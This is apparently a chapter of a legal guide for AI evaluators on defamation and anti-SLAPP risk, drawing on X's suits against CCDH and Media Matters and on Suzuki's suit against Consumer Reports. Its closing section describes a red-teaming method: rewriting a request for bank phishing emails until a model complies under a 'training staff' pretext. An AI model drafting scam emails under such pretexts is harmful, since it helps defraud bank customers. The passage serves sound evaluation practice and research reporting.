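Judge Breyer did not decide whether CCDH's research was accurate. X had a reasonable complaint about CCDH's estimate of $19 million in ad revenue from the ten accounts, which depends on assumptions about how many ads users see and what advertisers pay. The report cited a Brandwatch blog post for advertising prices, not X's sales records. But X could have contested the estimate by publishing the actual revenue, or sued for defamation and tried to prove the estimate false.

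X appealed, and the ACLU, EFF and Knight First Amendment Institute's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2024) supported CCDH. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, did not hear arguments until September 30, 2026. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*, reported that the judges seemed skeptical of X. One questioned its claim for contract damages, and another doubted that the nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information. The judges did not rule that day, so CCDH's win was still uncertain more than three years after X sued.

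Other researchers may have changed their plans because of the lawsuit. Breyer cited a 2023 survey of 167 academics and researchers that found more than 100 studies of X had been canceled, stalled or redirected. Over half of those interviewed said they feared a lawsuit over their findings or data. X had restricted researchers' access to its data around that time, so the lawsuit probably does not explain all of the disrupted studies.

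### The case against Media Matters

In November 2023 Media Matters, a progressive group that monitors conservative media, published screenshots of major companies' advertisements next to pro-Nazi posts on X. Musk promised a "thermonuclear lawsuit", and within days X sued Media Matters in federal court in Fort Worth, Texas. X accused the group of business disparagement (harming a business with malicious falsehoods) and of interfering with X's advertising contracts.

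X's argument that the article misled advertisers has some merit. The complaint, quoted in Wccftech's *The “Thermonuclear Lawsuit” Lobbed By Elon Musk’s X Against Media Matters*, alleges that Media Matters built an unrepresentative feed and refreshed it until ads appeared beside the offending posts. This supposedly generated 13 to 15 times as many ads per hour as an average user sees. X also said that only Media Matters had seen IBM's, Comcast's or Oracle's ads beside those posts. If so, an advertiser who took the screenshots as typical would have greatly overestimated the risk.

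Media Matters can reply that the screenshots were real and that X had assured brands it would protect them. A test designed to find rare failures is useful if readers know how hard the tester had to look. For example, an AI evaluator who gets one dangerous answer from 10,000 attempts should publish both numbers. X also has to prove that the article caused its losses. Musk had endorsed an antisemitic post the day before the article appeared, which gave advertisers another reason to leave.

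X sued Media Matters in Texas, although X was then a Nevada company based in San Francisco and Media Matters is based in Washington, D.C. In August 2024, Judge Reed O'Connor refused to dismiss the case. He held that Media Matters had targeted advertisers in Texas, including AT&T, and could therefore expect a lawsuit there, Fortune (2024) reported. He also refused to move the case to California, according to JDJournal's *Judge Rules Musk’s X Can Proceed with Defamation Lawsuit Against Media Matters*.

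O'Connor's finances made critics more suspicious of the choice of court. He bought and sold shares in Tesla, Musk's car company, in the year X sued, according to Law360's *X Corp. v Media Matters for America et al*. Tesla is not a party to the case, and a ruling about X's advertising would affect its share price indirectly at most. A judge who had not traded Tesla shares would have been easier to trust, though the trades do not show that O'Connor was biased.

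X's subsidiaries also sued Media Matters in Ireland and Singapore. X's earlier terms of service required disputes to be heard in San Francisco courts, and Media Matters relied on those terms to ask a California judge to stop the foreign cases. The judge agreed, but in December 2025 the Ninth Circuit reversed the injunction against the Irish case because Media Matters had waited too long (Varona, *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules*, 2025). *Media Matters’ Delay in Suing X Troubles Ninth Circuit Judges* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) puts the delay at 15 months. A defendant sued in several countries should check its contracts for such a clause as soon as the first lawsuit arrives. X has since changed its terms to send disputes to Texas, so the clause now favors X.

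### Discovery and its costs

When O'Connor refused to dismiss the case, he expected a trial in April 2025, according to Law & Crime's *'Sufficient allegations'*. The parties kept fighting over documents well past that date. X wanted the identities of Media Matters' donors, and O'Connor ordered the group to hand over donor records. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, paused that order in October 2024 because it was probably disproportionate to the needs of the case.

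X had more success getting information about how Media Matters produced its article. In April 2026 O'Connor ordered the group to give X employee lists and information about its editorial process (Brewer, 2026, *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists*). X must prove malice, so what the staff knew when they published is relevant. But the same records could help X identify critics and discourage people from talking to them. If a developer accused an AI evaluator of deliberately publishing false results, the evaluator would face similar demands.

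Discovery may also help Media Matters defend its article. In July 2026, O'Connor ordered X to produce posts it had removed from extremist accounts, along with related internal messages, by August 31, according to JNS's *Judge orders X to share deleted antisemitic posts with Media Matters*. Courthouse News reported that the order exempted posts users had deleted themselves. Media Matters hopes to show that X knew what the extremist accounts were publishing, but the group must pay lawyers to review whatever X produces.

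The New York Times reported in July 2025 that Media Matters had run up about $15 million in legal fees in 20 months, or $750,000 a month. The Texas case accounts for only part of this, because the fees cover several disputes. A year of fees at that rate would be $9 million, about two-thirds of the $13.6 million METR received in contributions for 2024. The full $15 million is about a fifth of the $71 million in commitments that METR has since raised.

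Media Matters laid off about a dozen employees in May 2024. In *Judge who owns Tesla stock greenlights X lawsuit against critics*, Robertson attributed the layoffs to Musk's legal campaign. Media Matters may have had other financial problems, but money it spent on lawyers could not also pay for researchers. At the time of the layoffs, no court had found that its article was false or malicious.

In March 2026, Judge Jane Boyle dismissed X's separate lawsuit against the World Federation of Advertisers and several companies over an alleged boycott. X had not shown harm from an antitrust violation, even if its revenue had fallen, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s X Loses Suit Claiming Advertiser Boycott of Platform* (2026). The decision weakened X's broader account of what had happened to its advertising and showed that losing advertisers does not by itself give a company a legal claim, but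 it did not settle whether Media Matters lied.

### The Federal Trade Commission's demand

In May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer law, sent Media Matters a civil investigative demand. This works much like a subpoena, but the agency can issue it before any lawsuit exists. The FTC said it was investigating possible collusion among advertisers. Media Matters, which already had to produce documents in the Texas case, now faced a second legal dispute over the same subject.

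Media Matters sued the FTC in June. In August Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the FTC's demand with a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She found that the FTC had probably acted out of "retaliatory animus" rather than a genuine concern about competition, according to Techdirt's *Federal Judge Delivers Judicial Smackdown To FTC’s Politically Motivated Attack On Media* (2025). In October an appeals court refused to suspend her order.

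The FTC later settled. According to National Memo's *Fight, Don't Fold*, the agency withdrew the demand, promised never to issue a substantially similar one and stated in writing that Media Matters was not the target of any investigation. Angelo Carusone, the president of Media Matters, wrote the article, so its description of a "complete and total victory" is partisan, but the terms he lists are very favorable to his group.

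Motive was decisive in the FTC case in a way that it was not in X's lawsuits. The First Amendment forbids officials to punish people for their speech, so proof of retaliation can defeat an agency's demand for documents even when the agency could lawfully have asked somebody else for the same ones. It does not stop a private company with a valid claim from suing a critic it dislikes. An evaluator can therefore use retaliation as a defense against a demand from a hostile regulator, but not against a lawsuit from a hostile developer.

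### Commercial speech

Some evaluators could lose their anti-SLAPP protection because they sell services. California's anti-SLAPP statute exempts certain lawsuits over commercial speech, so that businesses cannot use it to defend misleading advertising. The exemption applies when the defendant mainly sells goods or services and the lawsuit concerns its factual claims about its own business or a competitor's. The defendant must also have made these claims to promote its sales or while delivering its product, and the audience must usually be customers or people who influence them.

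If Apollo advertised that a rival to its Watcher product missed half of all attacks, and the rival's maker sued, the exemption would probably apply. Publishing an evaluation that tests OpenAI's model for scheming is different, because Apollo does not compete with OpenAI in selling models and would be addressing the public. The case would be harder to decide if OpenAI started selling a competing monitor and Apollo cited the evaluation in its sales material.

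A confidential report can also fall outside California's anti-SLAPP statute even if the exemption does not apply. DoubleVerify, a company that rates websites for advertisers, told its paying clients that some sites run by FilmOn, a streaming company, contained adult material or infringed copyright. FilmOn sued. In 2019 the California Supreme Court held that the statute did not protect the reports, because DoubleVerify had sent them privately to clients for business purposes and had not contributed to public debate. The court did not decide whether the ratings were accurate.

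An evaluator that privately tells an investor that a developer's model is unsafe would be in a position similar to DoubleVerify's. Publishing the finding would give it a much better chance of winning the motion. Nonprofits such as METR also prepare private reports for developers. Publishing a summary could help them show that their work informs the public, but developers' confidentiality terms may prevent this.

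### Why the court matters

X could sue Media Matters in federal court in Texas without facing an anti-SLAPP motion. Texas has an anti-SLAPP law, but the Fifth Circuit held in 2019 that federal courts could not apply it. Under *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins*, a 1938 Supreme Court case, federal judges hearing state-law claims must apply the state's substantive law but follow federal procedure. Other federal appeals courts disagree about whether this rule allows federal courts to apply equivalent laws.

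Anti-SLAPP laws are hard to classify as procedural or substantive because they use a procedure to protect a right. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure already let a judge dismiss a legally insufficient claim, or end a case before trial if the facts are not genuinely in dispute. Courts that reject anti-SLAPP motions reason that state law cannot add a more demanding test. Courts that allow them reason that the two sets of rules can operate together, and that plaintiffs would otherwise choose federal court to avoid the state's protections.

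| Federal appeals court | Area includes | Position on state anti-SLAPP motions |
|---|---|---|
| First Circuit | Maine, Massachusetts | Has applied Maine's law |
| Second Circuit | New York | Has refused to apply California's law |
| Fifth Circuit | Texas | Has refused to apply Texas's law |
| Ninth Circuit | California | Applies much of California's law |
| Eleventh Circuit | Georgia, Florida | Has refused to apply Georgia's motion to strike |
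| D.C. Circuit | Washington, D.C. | Has refused to apply the District's law |

The Ninth Circuit has weakened the protection in the federal courts it oversees. If the motion challenges only whether a claim is legally sufficient, as CCDH's did, the judge applies the ordinary federal test for dismissal. If it challenges the plaintiff's evidence, the judge generally has to allow discovery first, which is the expense the defendant was trying to avoid.

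In October 2025, the Ninth Circuit also ended the right to appeal immediately when a federal judge denies an anti-SLAPP motion, according to Cahill Gordon & Reindel's *Ninth Circuit Holds That Anti-SLAPP Denials Are Not Immediately Appealable* (2026). The court ruled in *Gopher Media v. Melone* that such appeals overlap too much with the merits of a case. A defendant can still ask the trial judge to certify the question for an early appeal, as Saul Ewing points out, but the judge can refuse.

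Federal courts in California may eventually stop hearing anti-SLAPP motions. Four judges in *Gopher Media* urged their colleagues to reconsider applying the statute in federal court. *Ninth Circuit Removes Right to Immediate Appeal From Denials of California Anti-SLAPP* (Turner, Laidman and colleagues, 2025) describes the ruling as preserving the statute's use there only "for now". State courts already offer much stronger protection, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Takes Sting Out of California Anti-SLAPP Law Again* (2025).

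An evaluator has little control over which court hears its case, since the plaintiff chooses first. Moving the case to California would not have guaranteed Media Matters an early win, because X had accused it of knowingly misleading advertisers, a kind of allegation X left out of its claims against CCDH. With enough evidence of that, X could have survived an anti-SLAPP motion in any court.

### The European Union's directive

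Directive 2024/1069, which the EU adopted in April 2024, sets minimum protections for people and organizations that face civil lawsuits over public participation. A defendant can ask for early dismissal of a manifestly unfounded claim, and the plaintiff then has to substantiate the claim. If the proceedings are abusive, which is possible even when a claim has some merit, the court can impose penalties and order the plaintiff to pay the defendant's full legal costs, unless they are excessive. The court can also make the plaintiff deposit money for the defendant's costs at the start.

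The directive lists signs of abuse, including excessive claims, intimidation and multiple lawsuits over similar matters. X's lawsuits against Media Matters in Texas, Ireland and Singapore would fit the last. A judge would still have to decide whether X had a legitimate reason for suing in three countries, such as different losses in each.

Early dismissal is harder to obtain than this list suggests, because a judge who finds a lawsuit abusive but not manifestly unfounded has to let it continue. Breyer needed 52 pages to explain what was wrong with X's claims against CCDH, so a European judge might not have considered them manifestly unfounded. CCDH would then have had to fund its defense to the end and hope to recover the cost.

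The directive also covers only civil and commercial cases with a cross-border element. It would not help a German evaluator sued by a German developer in a German court if everything relevant to the dispute was in Germany. It does not cover criminal defamation, which some member states still prosecute, or complaints to regulators. Member states may choose to give defendants stronger protection.

Under one provision, a person or organization based in a member state can seek compensation in its home courts for an abusive lawsuit brought outside the EU by a plaintiff based outside the EU. X's California lawsuit against CCDH also named the European Climate Foundation, which is based in The Hague. A Dutch evaluator in the same position could ask a Dutch court to order the American plaintiff to pay the evaluator's US legal costs. The evaluator would have to prove that the lawsuit was abusive and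 might struggle to collect, but a developer with offices in Europe would have assets there.

Member states had until May 7, 2026 to put the directive into national law. Malta did so in 2024, but most governments were still drafting or debating their laws in 2025. Until a country does so, a defendant sued by a private company generally cannot rely on the directive itself. An evaluator's protection therefore depends on which member state's court hears the case, much as it depends on the federal circuit in the United States.

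### When an auditor sues a complainant

An auditor might also want to sue, such as over a false misconduct report filed under AB 1405. In the earlier invented example, a consultant secretly working for a competitor sent California a 60-page report claiming that the auditing firm Alder used unrecognized methods. If Alder sued him for defamation, he could file an anti-SLAPP motion, because the statute covers statements to government bodies as well as public criticism. Alder would then have to show that it could win.

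It almost certainly could not. Section 47(b) of California's Civil Code makes statements in official proceedings privileged, and courts extend that privilege to reports that ask an agency to investigate somebody. The privilege blocks nearly all claims for damages, even if the filer lied out of malice. The judge would strike Alder's claim and order it to pay the consultant's legal fees. At $600 an hour, 60 hours of work on the motion would cost Alder $36,000, on top of its own legal bill.

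This seems unfair to Alder, but a weaker privilege would also expose honest filers to lawsuits. The engineer in the example correctly reported that Alder's lead tester had worked for the audited company too recently. If an auditor could sue her by calling her a liar, she might need a lawyer before filling in the state's form. The privilege protects her without requiring a judge to examine her motives first.

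Since 2021, California's privilege has not covered reports to law enforcement that the filer knows are false or makes with reckless disregard for the truth. This exception probably would not apply to an ordinary misconduct report, because the Government Operations Agency, which will receive those reports, is not primarily a law enforcement agency.

A malicious prosecution claim can also survive the privilege. Alder would have to show that the consultant, acting with malice and without reasonable grounds, caused an official proceeding that ended in Alder's favor. If the agency ignored his report, Alder would probably have no proceeding to sue over.

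The commercial speech exemption might prevent the consultant from using an anti-SLAPP motion, because the exemption can cover statements that a seller makes about a competitor in a regulatory investigation. Alder would have to show that the consultant filed the report to help the competitor win business. Even then, the privilege would defeat Alder's defamation claim, so the exemption would mainly spare Alder from paying the consultant's legal fees.

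Alder has a better chance if the consultant repeats his accusations to the press. Section 47(b) generally does not cover statements to journalists or the public, even if they repeat a privileged report word for word. Alder would still have to prove that the accusations were false and, if a court considered Alder a public figure, that the consultant knew they were false or recklessly disregarded the truth. The possibility of such a lawsuit partly addresses the problem that screening cannot stop a filer from publicizing an empty complaint.

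Threats can also lose anti-SLAPP protection. In *Flatley v. Mauro* (2006), the California Supreme Court refused it to a lawyer whose demand letter amounted to criminal extortion. He had threatened to publicly accuse the dancer Michael Flatley of rape, and to report other alleged offenses to the authorities, unless Flatley paid. A developer's employee who threatened to report Alder unless it paid could lose protection in the same way. The outcome would be less certain if the employee demanded that Alder soften its findings, because extortion usually involves money, property or an official act.

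### Sham petitions

Filers also have a federal defense, the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases from the 1960s. It protects people from antitrust liability for petitioning the government, even if they want to harm a competitor. In 1972 the Court extended it to petitions to agencies and courts, and lower courts have since applied it to many claims outside antitrust law. A developer could raise this defense if an evaluator accused it of suing for an unlawful purpose.

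The doctrine does not protect sham petitions. In *Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures* (1993), hotel operators claimed that film studios had sued them over copyright only to suppress competition. The studios had lost their copyright case, but the Supreme Court held that it was not a sham because they had reasonable grounds to bring it. The Court set out a two-part test.

1. The lawsuit must be objectively baseless, meaning that no reasonable litigant could realistically expect to succeed.
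2. If it is, the court examines the filer's motive. The filer must have been trying to harm a competitor through the process itself rather than through its outcome.

Both parts of the test correspond closely to terms in the earlier inequality. Under the first part, a court decides whether p, the chance of success, was close to zero on any reasonable view. The court considers the second part, whether the filer wanted D, the benefit of burdening the target, only if p was that low. A complaint with a modest but realistic chance of success is not a sham, even if the filer would have brought it for the burden alone, so many strategic complaints keep their protection.

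The order of the two parts protects honest filers. Courts consider the merits first, so a judge can end the case as soon as the complaint proves reasonable. If they started with motive, an auditor could demand a complainant's private messages to look for signs of a grudge. The engineer's correct report about Alder's tester would pass even if her manager had suggested it out of resentment.

The consultant's report is harder to classify. He was wrong about Alder's methods, but there may be no recognized standards for monitoring AI agents, so a reasonable person might have expected the agency to agree with him. Alder's best evidence would be an email from him admitting that his claims were nonsense and that he only wanted to keep Alder busy. Even this would not be enough if the claims turned out to be reasonable. Alder would also need discovery to find the email, and the consultant's anti-SLAPP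 motion in state court would normally pause discovery before Alder could request it.

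## Product testers sued over their methods

X accused Media Matters of refreshing a feed until the advertisements it wanted appeared beside extremist posts. The carmaker Suzuki made a similar accusation in 1996, when it sued Consumers Union, the nonprofit publisher of *Consumer Reports*. Suzuki claimed that the magazine's staff had kept driving the Samurai, a small sport utility vehicle, until it tipped over. The lawsuit lasted eight years and never reached a jury, but the judges' opinions describe the disputed test in unusual detail.

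### The Samurai test

In the Ninth Circuit's *Suzuki Motor Corporation v. Consumers Union of United States, Inc.* (2003), Judge A. Wallace Tashima described the test almost run by run. On April 20, 1988, Consumers Union drove the Suzuki Samurai and three other vehicles through a lane-change course it had used since 1973. Drivers swerved left around an obstacle and then back into their lane, as if avoiding a child who had run into the road. Two staff drivers made 37 runs in the Samurai without tipping it, and one of them rated it above the other three vehicles. A former employee later testified that the article's editor then told a driver, "If you can't find someone to roll this car, I will."

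David Pittle, the organization's technical director, drove next, though he was not a test driver. On his tenth run he turned too wide and steered back sharply. Two wheels left the ground, and an onlooker shouted "yeah!"

Consumers Union then changed the course to reproduce Pittle's mistake. Drivers now had 50 feet to steer around the obstacle instead of 60, and the obstacle stood three feet further to the left.

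| Date (1988) | Course | Driver | Clean runs | Then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 20 | Original | Sheehan | 16 | No tip |
| April 20 | Original | Small | 21 | No tip |
| April 20 | Original | Pittle | 9 | Two wheels lifted |
| April 26 | Modified | Wood | 14 | Tipped |
| April 26 | Modified | Small | 1 | Tipped |
| May 12 | Modified | Small | 4 | Tipped |
| May 12 | Modified | Wood | 1 | Tipped |

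None of the other vehicles tipped on the modified course. Consumers Union rated the Samurai "Not Acceptable" in its July 1988 issue. In the article, it reported that the Samurai had done well on the original course and that an inexperienced driver had then tipped it, and it described how the testers had moved the cones.

Pittle was less careful at a press conference in June, where he called the modified course "benign" and said the other vehicles had passed it with a "yawn". He later conceded that "benign" was inaccurate. One of the other vehicles, the Isuzu Trooper, had hit cones on three of its four runs.

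The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) criticized the test that September. It said the results were not repeatable and depended on the driver, and that the right driver could probably roll any vehicle of this type. It also found that the Ford Bronco II was involved in rollover crashes more than three times as often as the Samurai. Consumers Union replied that NHTSA appeared to have counted only fatal crashes. In another of the agency's databases, the Samurai had rolled over in 64% of its single-vehicle accidents, more than double the average for sport utility vehicles.

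Consumers Union repeated or mentioned the rating at least 24 times over the next eight years. Suzuki sued after an anniversary issue in January 1996 stated that the Samurai "easily rolls over in turns". By then it was too late to sue over many of the earlier statements, but the new statement gave Suzuki another chance. An AI evaluator that keeps citing an old result takes a similar risk, especially if critics have since found problems with that result.

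### Actual malice and the Bose loudspeaker

Suzuki could not have won just by proving that the test was flawed. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan*, a 1964 Supreme Court case, public officials who sue for defamation must prove "actual malice", and courts later extended the rule to public figures. Actual malice means that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true, not that they bore ill will. A speaker is reckless only if they seriously doubted the statement when they made it, so ordinary carelessness does not qualify. The plaintiff must prove actual malice with clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard than the "more likely than not" used in most civil cases.

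An earlier case against Consumers Union shows how much error this rule allows. In 1970 *Consumer Reports* wrote that instruments heard through the Bose 901 loudspeaker "tended to wander about the room". Arnold Seligson, the engineer who ran the listening test, had actually heard the sound move along the wall between the two speakers. Bose sued. Seligson testified that he had meant "along the wall", but the trial judge did not believe him and found actual malice. Another judge set damages of about $115,000, mostly for 824 lost sales.

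An appeals court overturned the award, and the Supreme Court agreed in *Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union of United States, Inc.* (1984). Justice John Paul Stevens reasoned that Seligson had made a mistake and later refused to admit it, but that this did not prove he had noticed the mistake when he wrote the sentence. The Court also held that appeals judges must examine the evidence of actual malice for themselves instead of deferring to the trial judge.

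Suppose an AI evaluator writes that a model "copied itself" to another server, when the model had copied only its configuration files. A well-known developer would probably lose a defamation suit over the claim if the evaluator believed it was true. The evaluator would be at greater legal risk if it repeated the claim after the developer sent proof of the error.

The protection is not certain, because the Supreme Court expressly left open whether the actual malice rule applies to criticism of a product rather than a person or company. Suzuki accepted the rule for its appeal, so the Ninth Circuit did not settle the question either.

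### The judges' disagreement

The trial judge dismissed Suzuki's case in May 2000, according to The Auto Channel (2002). She granted summary judgment, which ends a case before trial if no reasonable jury could find for the other side. The appeals judges therefore had to read the evidence in the way most favorable to Suzuki. A three-judge panel reinstated the case by two votes to one in June 2002 and issued amended opinions in May 2003.

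Tashima thought a jury could conclude that Consumers Union had rigged the test. He pointed to the timing of the course change, the repeated runs until the Samurai tipped, and the staff's remarks. Consumers Union also had a possible financial motive, because it had taken on heavy debt for a new headquarters and used the Samurai story in its fundraising. Tashima accepted that Consumers Union could plausibly have acted in good faith, but he said a jury should choose between the two accounts.

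His other reason was that Consumers Union had answered most of NHTSA's criticisms but not the objection that the driver influenced the result. A jury could infer that Consumers Union had avoided investigating because it expected to find that its rating was wrong.

Judge Susan Graber agreed with Tashima about only two statements. The first was that the Samurai "easily" rolls over, when the evidence suggested that drivers had to coax it. The second, in a 1996 background paper, was that Consumers Union had developed the modified course "because" it had discovered the Samurai's tendency to roll over. Graber thought a jury could find that Consumers Union had designed the course to create that tendency. Judge Warren Ferguson would have dismissed everything. Two judges therefore supported the suit only over those two statements, which makes the decision less threatening to testers than Tashima's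 opinion alone would suggest.

Ferguson argued that a consumer group naturally starts by suspecting that a product may be dangerous, and tests harder when it sees a warning sign. The Samurai had already rolled onto its side at 15 mph while an employee was breaking it in. He wrote that the staff's remarks might show bias, but that bias alone cannot prove actual malice.

Consumers Union asked the full court to rehear the case. Thirteen judges let the decision stand and eleven dissented, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which supported Consumers Union. Judge Alex Kozinski wrote for the dissenters that the magazine had told readers exactly how it tested the car, so they could judge the method's fairness themselves. He compared changing the course to changing the load in a test of clothes dryers. If a tester hears that one brand catches fire but standard loads cause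 no trouble, he argued, it is reasonable to try the more flammable fabrics that people have started to buy. If only that brand burns, the difference is real. Kozinski added that NHTSA later considered using Consumers Union's maneuver in a government rollover test.

Kozinski is persuasive about the 1988 article but less so about the anniversary issue, which he thought readers would understand in light of the original. Someone who read the short caption in 1996 would have had to find an eight-year-old magazine to learn that the Samurai had done well on the standard course.

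### The settlement and its cost

Consumers Union appealed to the Supreme Court, arguing that the Ninth Circuit had not carried out the independent review that *Bose* requires. The Court declined to hear the case in November 2003. The parties settled on July 8, 2004. Neither admitted fault or paid the other, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Consumer Reports and Suzuki settle defamation suit* (2004). In a joint statement, Consumers Union said it had never meant to imply that the Samurai easily rolls over in routine driving, but it did not retract the rating. In a note above the online copy of its *Reply Brief for the Petitioner* (2013), the organization says it stands fully behind the test.

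Consumers Union could easily have published that clarification in 1996. Suzuki might have sued anyway, because it also alleged fraud, but a prompt correction would have removed one of the two statements that Graber thought a jury should consider.

By September 1999, Consumers Union had reportedly spent more than $10 million defending itself against Suzuki and against Isuzu, which had brought a similar lawsuit. The two companies had spent more than $25 million. The cost of filing (C in the earlier inequality) was therefore very high, and neither company could have expected to profit merely by wasting a magazine's time. Richard Samp, whose foundation had supported Suzuki in court, said that libel plaintiffs often care more about clearing their name than about money. Suzuki may have sincerely believed that the test was unfair, or wanted to discourage future bad reviews, or both. No court ever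 decided whether Consumers Union had rigged the test.

### MeetingTV's lawsuit against Koi Security

A 2026 case raises the same question about an analysis that may have relied on AI. On December 30, 2025, the cybersecurity company Koi Security published a report about a Chinese hacking operation it called DarkSpectre. The report listed web domains that Koi connected to the operation, including one that belonged to MeetingTV, a US videoconferencing startup. Security companies use such lists to decide which websites to block, and MeetingTV says that customers around the world lost access to its service.

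MeetingTV complained to Koi, which removed the domain on February 12 and said there was "no evidence" connecting it to the hackers. By then, 44 days after publication, other companies had copied the listing. Some still blocked MeetingTV or labeled it a risk in June, according to Axios' *Lawsuit accuses AI security company of publishing hallucinated findings* (2026).

MeetingTV sued Koi in federal court in Southern California on March 18, and in May it added Palo Alto Networks, which had bought Koi in April. MeetingTV alleges that Koi's AI system, Wings, invented the connection and that Koi published it without adequate human checks. MeetingTV's main evidence is a browser extension that Koi's report cited as a link between two hacking campaigns. *Palo Alto-Owned KOI Security Accused Of Publishing AI Hallucinated Findings* (Asokan, 2026) gives the extension's name as "Twitter X Video Downloader".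 MeetingTV says it cannot find the extension among the ID numbers in the report and claims the extension does not exist.

Koi's correction makes the original listing hard to defend. The claim that AI caused the error is much weaker. Koi uses AI to analyze software, but Axios found no direct evidence in MeetingTV's filings that AI was responsible. An analyst could have copied the wrong name or left an ID number off the list.

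MeetingTV also alleges that Koi published the report during acquisition talks to show off its AI platform, according to SC Media's *Palo Alto Networks and Koi Security sued over alleged AI hallucinations*. Tashima treated Consumers Union's debts as something that could support other evidence of actual malice but not replace it, and a court would probably treat Koi's alleged motive the same way.

Koi and Palo Alto argue that the report is protected speech on a public issue and never accused MeetingTV of being the hacker. They say the blocks could have other causes, including earlier complaints about MeetingTV and a report by Proofpoint, another security firm. MeetingTV's chief executive, Michael Robertson, says Proofpoint quickly resolved its dispute with the company. Koi and Palo Alto are literally correct that the report did not call MeetingTV the hacker, but this does not fully answer MeetingTV,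 because a company can block a listed domain without believing that its owner is a spy.

Palo Alto also told the court that the report was "safety research, not competitive mudslinging", according to CTech's *Palo Alto Networks and Koi Security sued over alleged AI error*. That distinction would matter in an anti-SLAPP motion because of the commercial speech exemption. Palo Alto moved to dismiss the lawsuit around the end of June 2026, and news coverage through early July reported no ruling.

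MeetingTV may have an easier standard to meet than Suzuki did. If the court considers MeetingTV a private company rather than a public figure, it may need to prove only that Koi was negligent to recover its actual losses from defamation, though it would still have to prove actual malice to win punitive damages. OpenAI or Anthropic would almost certainly count as a public figure in a dispute about the safety of its models. A small startup might not, so AI evaluators should check their claims about startups with particular care.

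### Strong and weak challenges

A change of method is weak grounds for a challenge if the tester disclosed it and had a good reason. Kozinski contrasted the Samurai test with an NBC broadcast about General Motors trucks. NBC had secretly attached rockets to the trucks to make them explode in staged crashes. Viewers could not discount the result because they did not know about the rockets.

Missing run counts are a better objection to the Samurai test. The passages of the article that Kozinski quoted give the positions of the cones but not the number of runs each vehicle made. Tashima's opinion describes 24 Samurai runs on the modified course, and four of them, or one in six, ended in a tip. The Trooper made four runs. If it were exactly as likely to tip as the Samurai, it would have a (5/6)⁴, or 48%, chance of completing all four without tipping. Its clean record is therefore weak evidence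 that it was safer.

The results for vehicles other than the Samurai are more convincing when combined. Consumers Union ran these vehicles through the modified course in five sessions over two days. If each session had four runs, and each run had a one-in-six chance of ending in a tip, the chance of no tips in 20 runs is (5/6)²⁰, or less than 3%. The Samurai would then almost certainly be less stable than the group as a whole. But the opinion gives a run count only for the Trooper's session. If the other four sessions had just one run each, there would be eight runs in total, and the chance of no tips would be 23%. With a complete log, either the comparison would have been much harder to attack or readers could have seen that it was weak.

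Suzuki's best objections were to the words "easily", "benign" and "yawn", which went beyond the results. An evaluator can avoid this problem by stating the result in numbers and using the same numbers in its press release.

### Changing prompts until a model fails

AI evaluators often change a test after the product passes it, as Consumers Union did, because rewriting a prompt takes much less work than moving traffic cones. Suppose an invented evaluator called Linden tests whether a model made by Northgate, the developer from the earlier example, will write emails that trick bank customers into revealing their passwords. The model refuses all 200 of Linden's standard prompts, so Linden keeps rewriting the request. In the 40th rewrite, Linden claims to be training bank staff to recognize scams, and the model writes the email.

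This one failure could be luck. If the model failed at random 1% of the time, whatever the wording, Linden would have a 91% chance of seeing at least one failure in 240 attempts. To find out, Linden sends the successful prompt another 100 times. The new wording probably made little difference if the model writes only one email, but if it writes 30, Linden has found a real weakness.

Searching for a weakness in this way is legitimate, because a criminal can also rewrite a request 40 times, and a model that resists only standard prompts is not very secure. Whether Linden misleads anyone depends on what it publishes.

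| Linden's claim | Is it fair? |
|---|---|
| "After 40 rewrites, we found a prompt that worked in 30 of 100 repeat attempts" | Yes. Readers can see how hard Linden had to look and how reliable the prompt is |
| "Northgate's model readily writes scam emails" | No. It refused every standard prompt and 39 rewrites |
| "Northgate's model writes scam emails 30% of the time" | No. The figure applies to one prompt, which Linden chose because it had worked |
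| "Northgate's model is less safe than its rival's" | Only if Linden searched equally hard for a prompt that works on the rival |

The comparison with a rival is the easiest to get wrong. Because Linden tuned the prompt to Northgate's model, a rival's model that refuses it 100 times may look much safer, even though another 40 rewrites might have defeated that model too. NHTSA noted the same weakness when it considered Consumers Union's maneuver, since a course tuned to one vehicle may not be the hardest for another. Linden could rewrite the prompt 40 times for each model, then test each model 100 times with the prompt that worked best against it.

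Using AI to score the answers adds another source of error. Suppose Linden collects 10,000 answers, of which 20 are real scam emails, and uses a second AI model to find them. The second model catches all 20 but wrongly flags about 100 harmless answers, or 1% of the rest. Five out of every six flagged answers would be harmless. A person could read all 120 in a day. If Linden reported 120 scam emails without reading them, Northgate would have a strong complaint, and if Linden already knew about the second model's errors, Northgate could argue that Linden had been reckless.

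### Records as a defense

Linden could respond to most accusations with a complete log of its prompts and the model's answers, including refusals, that records the date, model version and settings for each. It should save the answers because Northgate may change or retire the model before a court hears the case, and nobody could then repeat the test.

Linden should also write down when it plans to stop testing and why it makes each change. Tashima noted that the evidence did not show whether Pittle had always planned to make ten runs or had stopped because the Samurai tipped. A dated test plan would have settled that, and a note from April 1988 explaining the new course would have been more convincing than testimony years later.

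A videotape of the Samurai test recorded someone saying "All right Ricky baby" after a driver named Rick tipped the car. Five employees signed a sworn statement that the speaker was the former colleague who had testified about the editor's remark. One of the five later admitted that he had said it himself. Suzuki called the sworn statement an attempt to discredit the witness, while Consumers Union offered an innocent explanation.

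Suzuki also took some of its best quotations from the tape. An AI evaluator's chat messages could be just as embarrassing, and a plaintiff would obtain them through discovery. Evaluators can still delete interview notes on a fixed schedule to protect their sources, but they should keep the test logs, which are usually the best evidence that a result is real.

Publishing the whole log may be unsafe if it contains prompts that criminals could use. Linden could instead give it to Northgate or to a neutral reviewer. It could also publish a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the log, so that it can later prove it did not edit the log after the dispute began.

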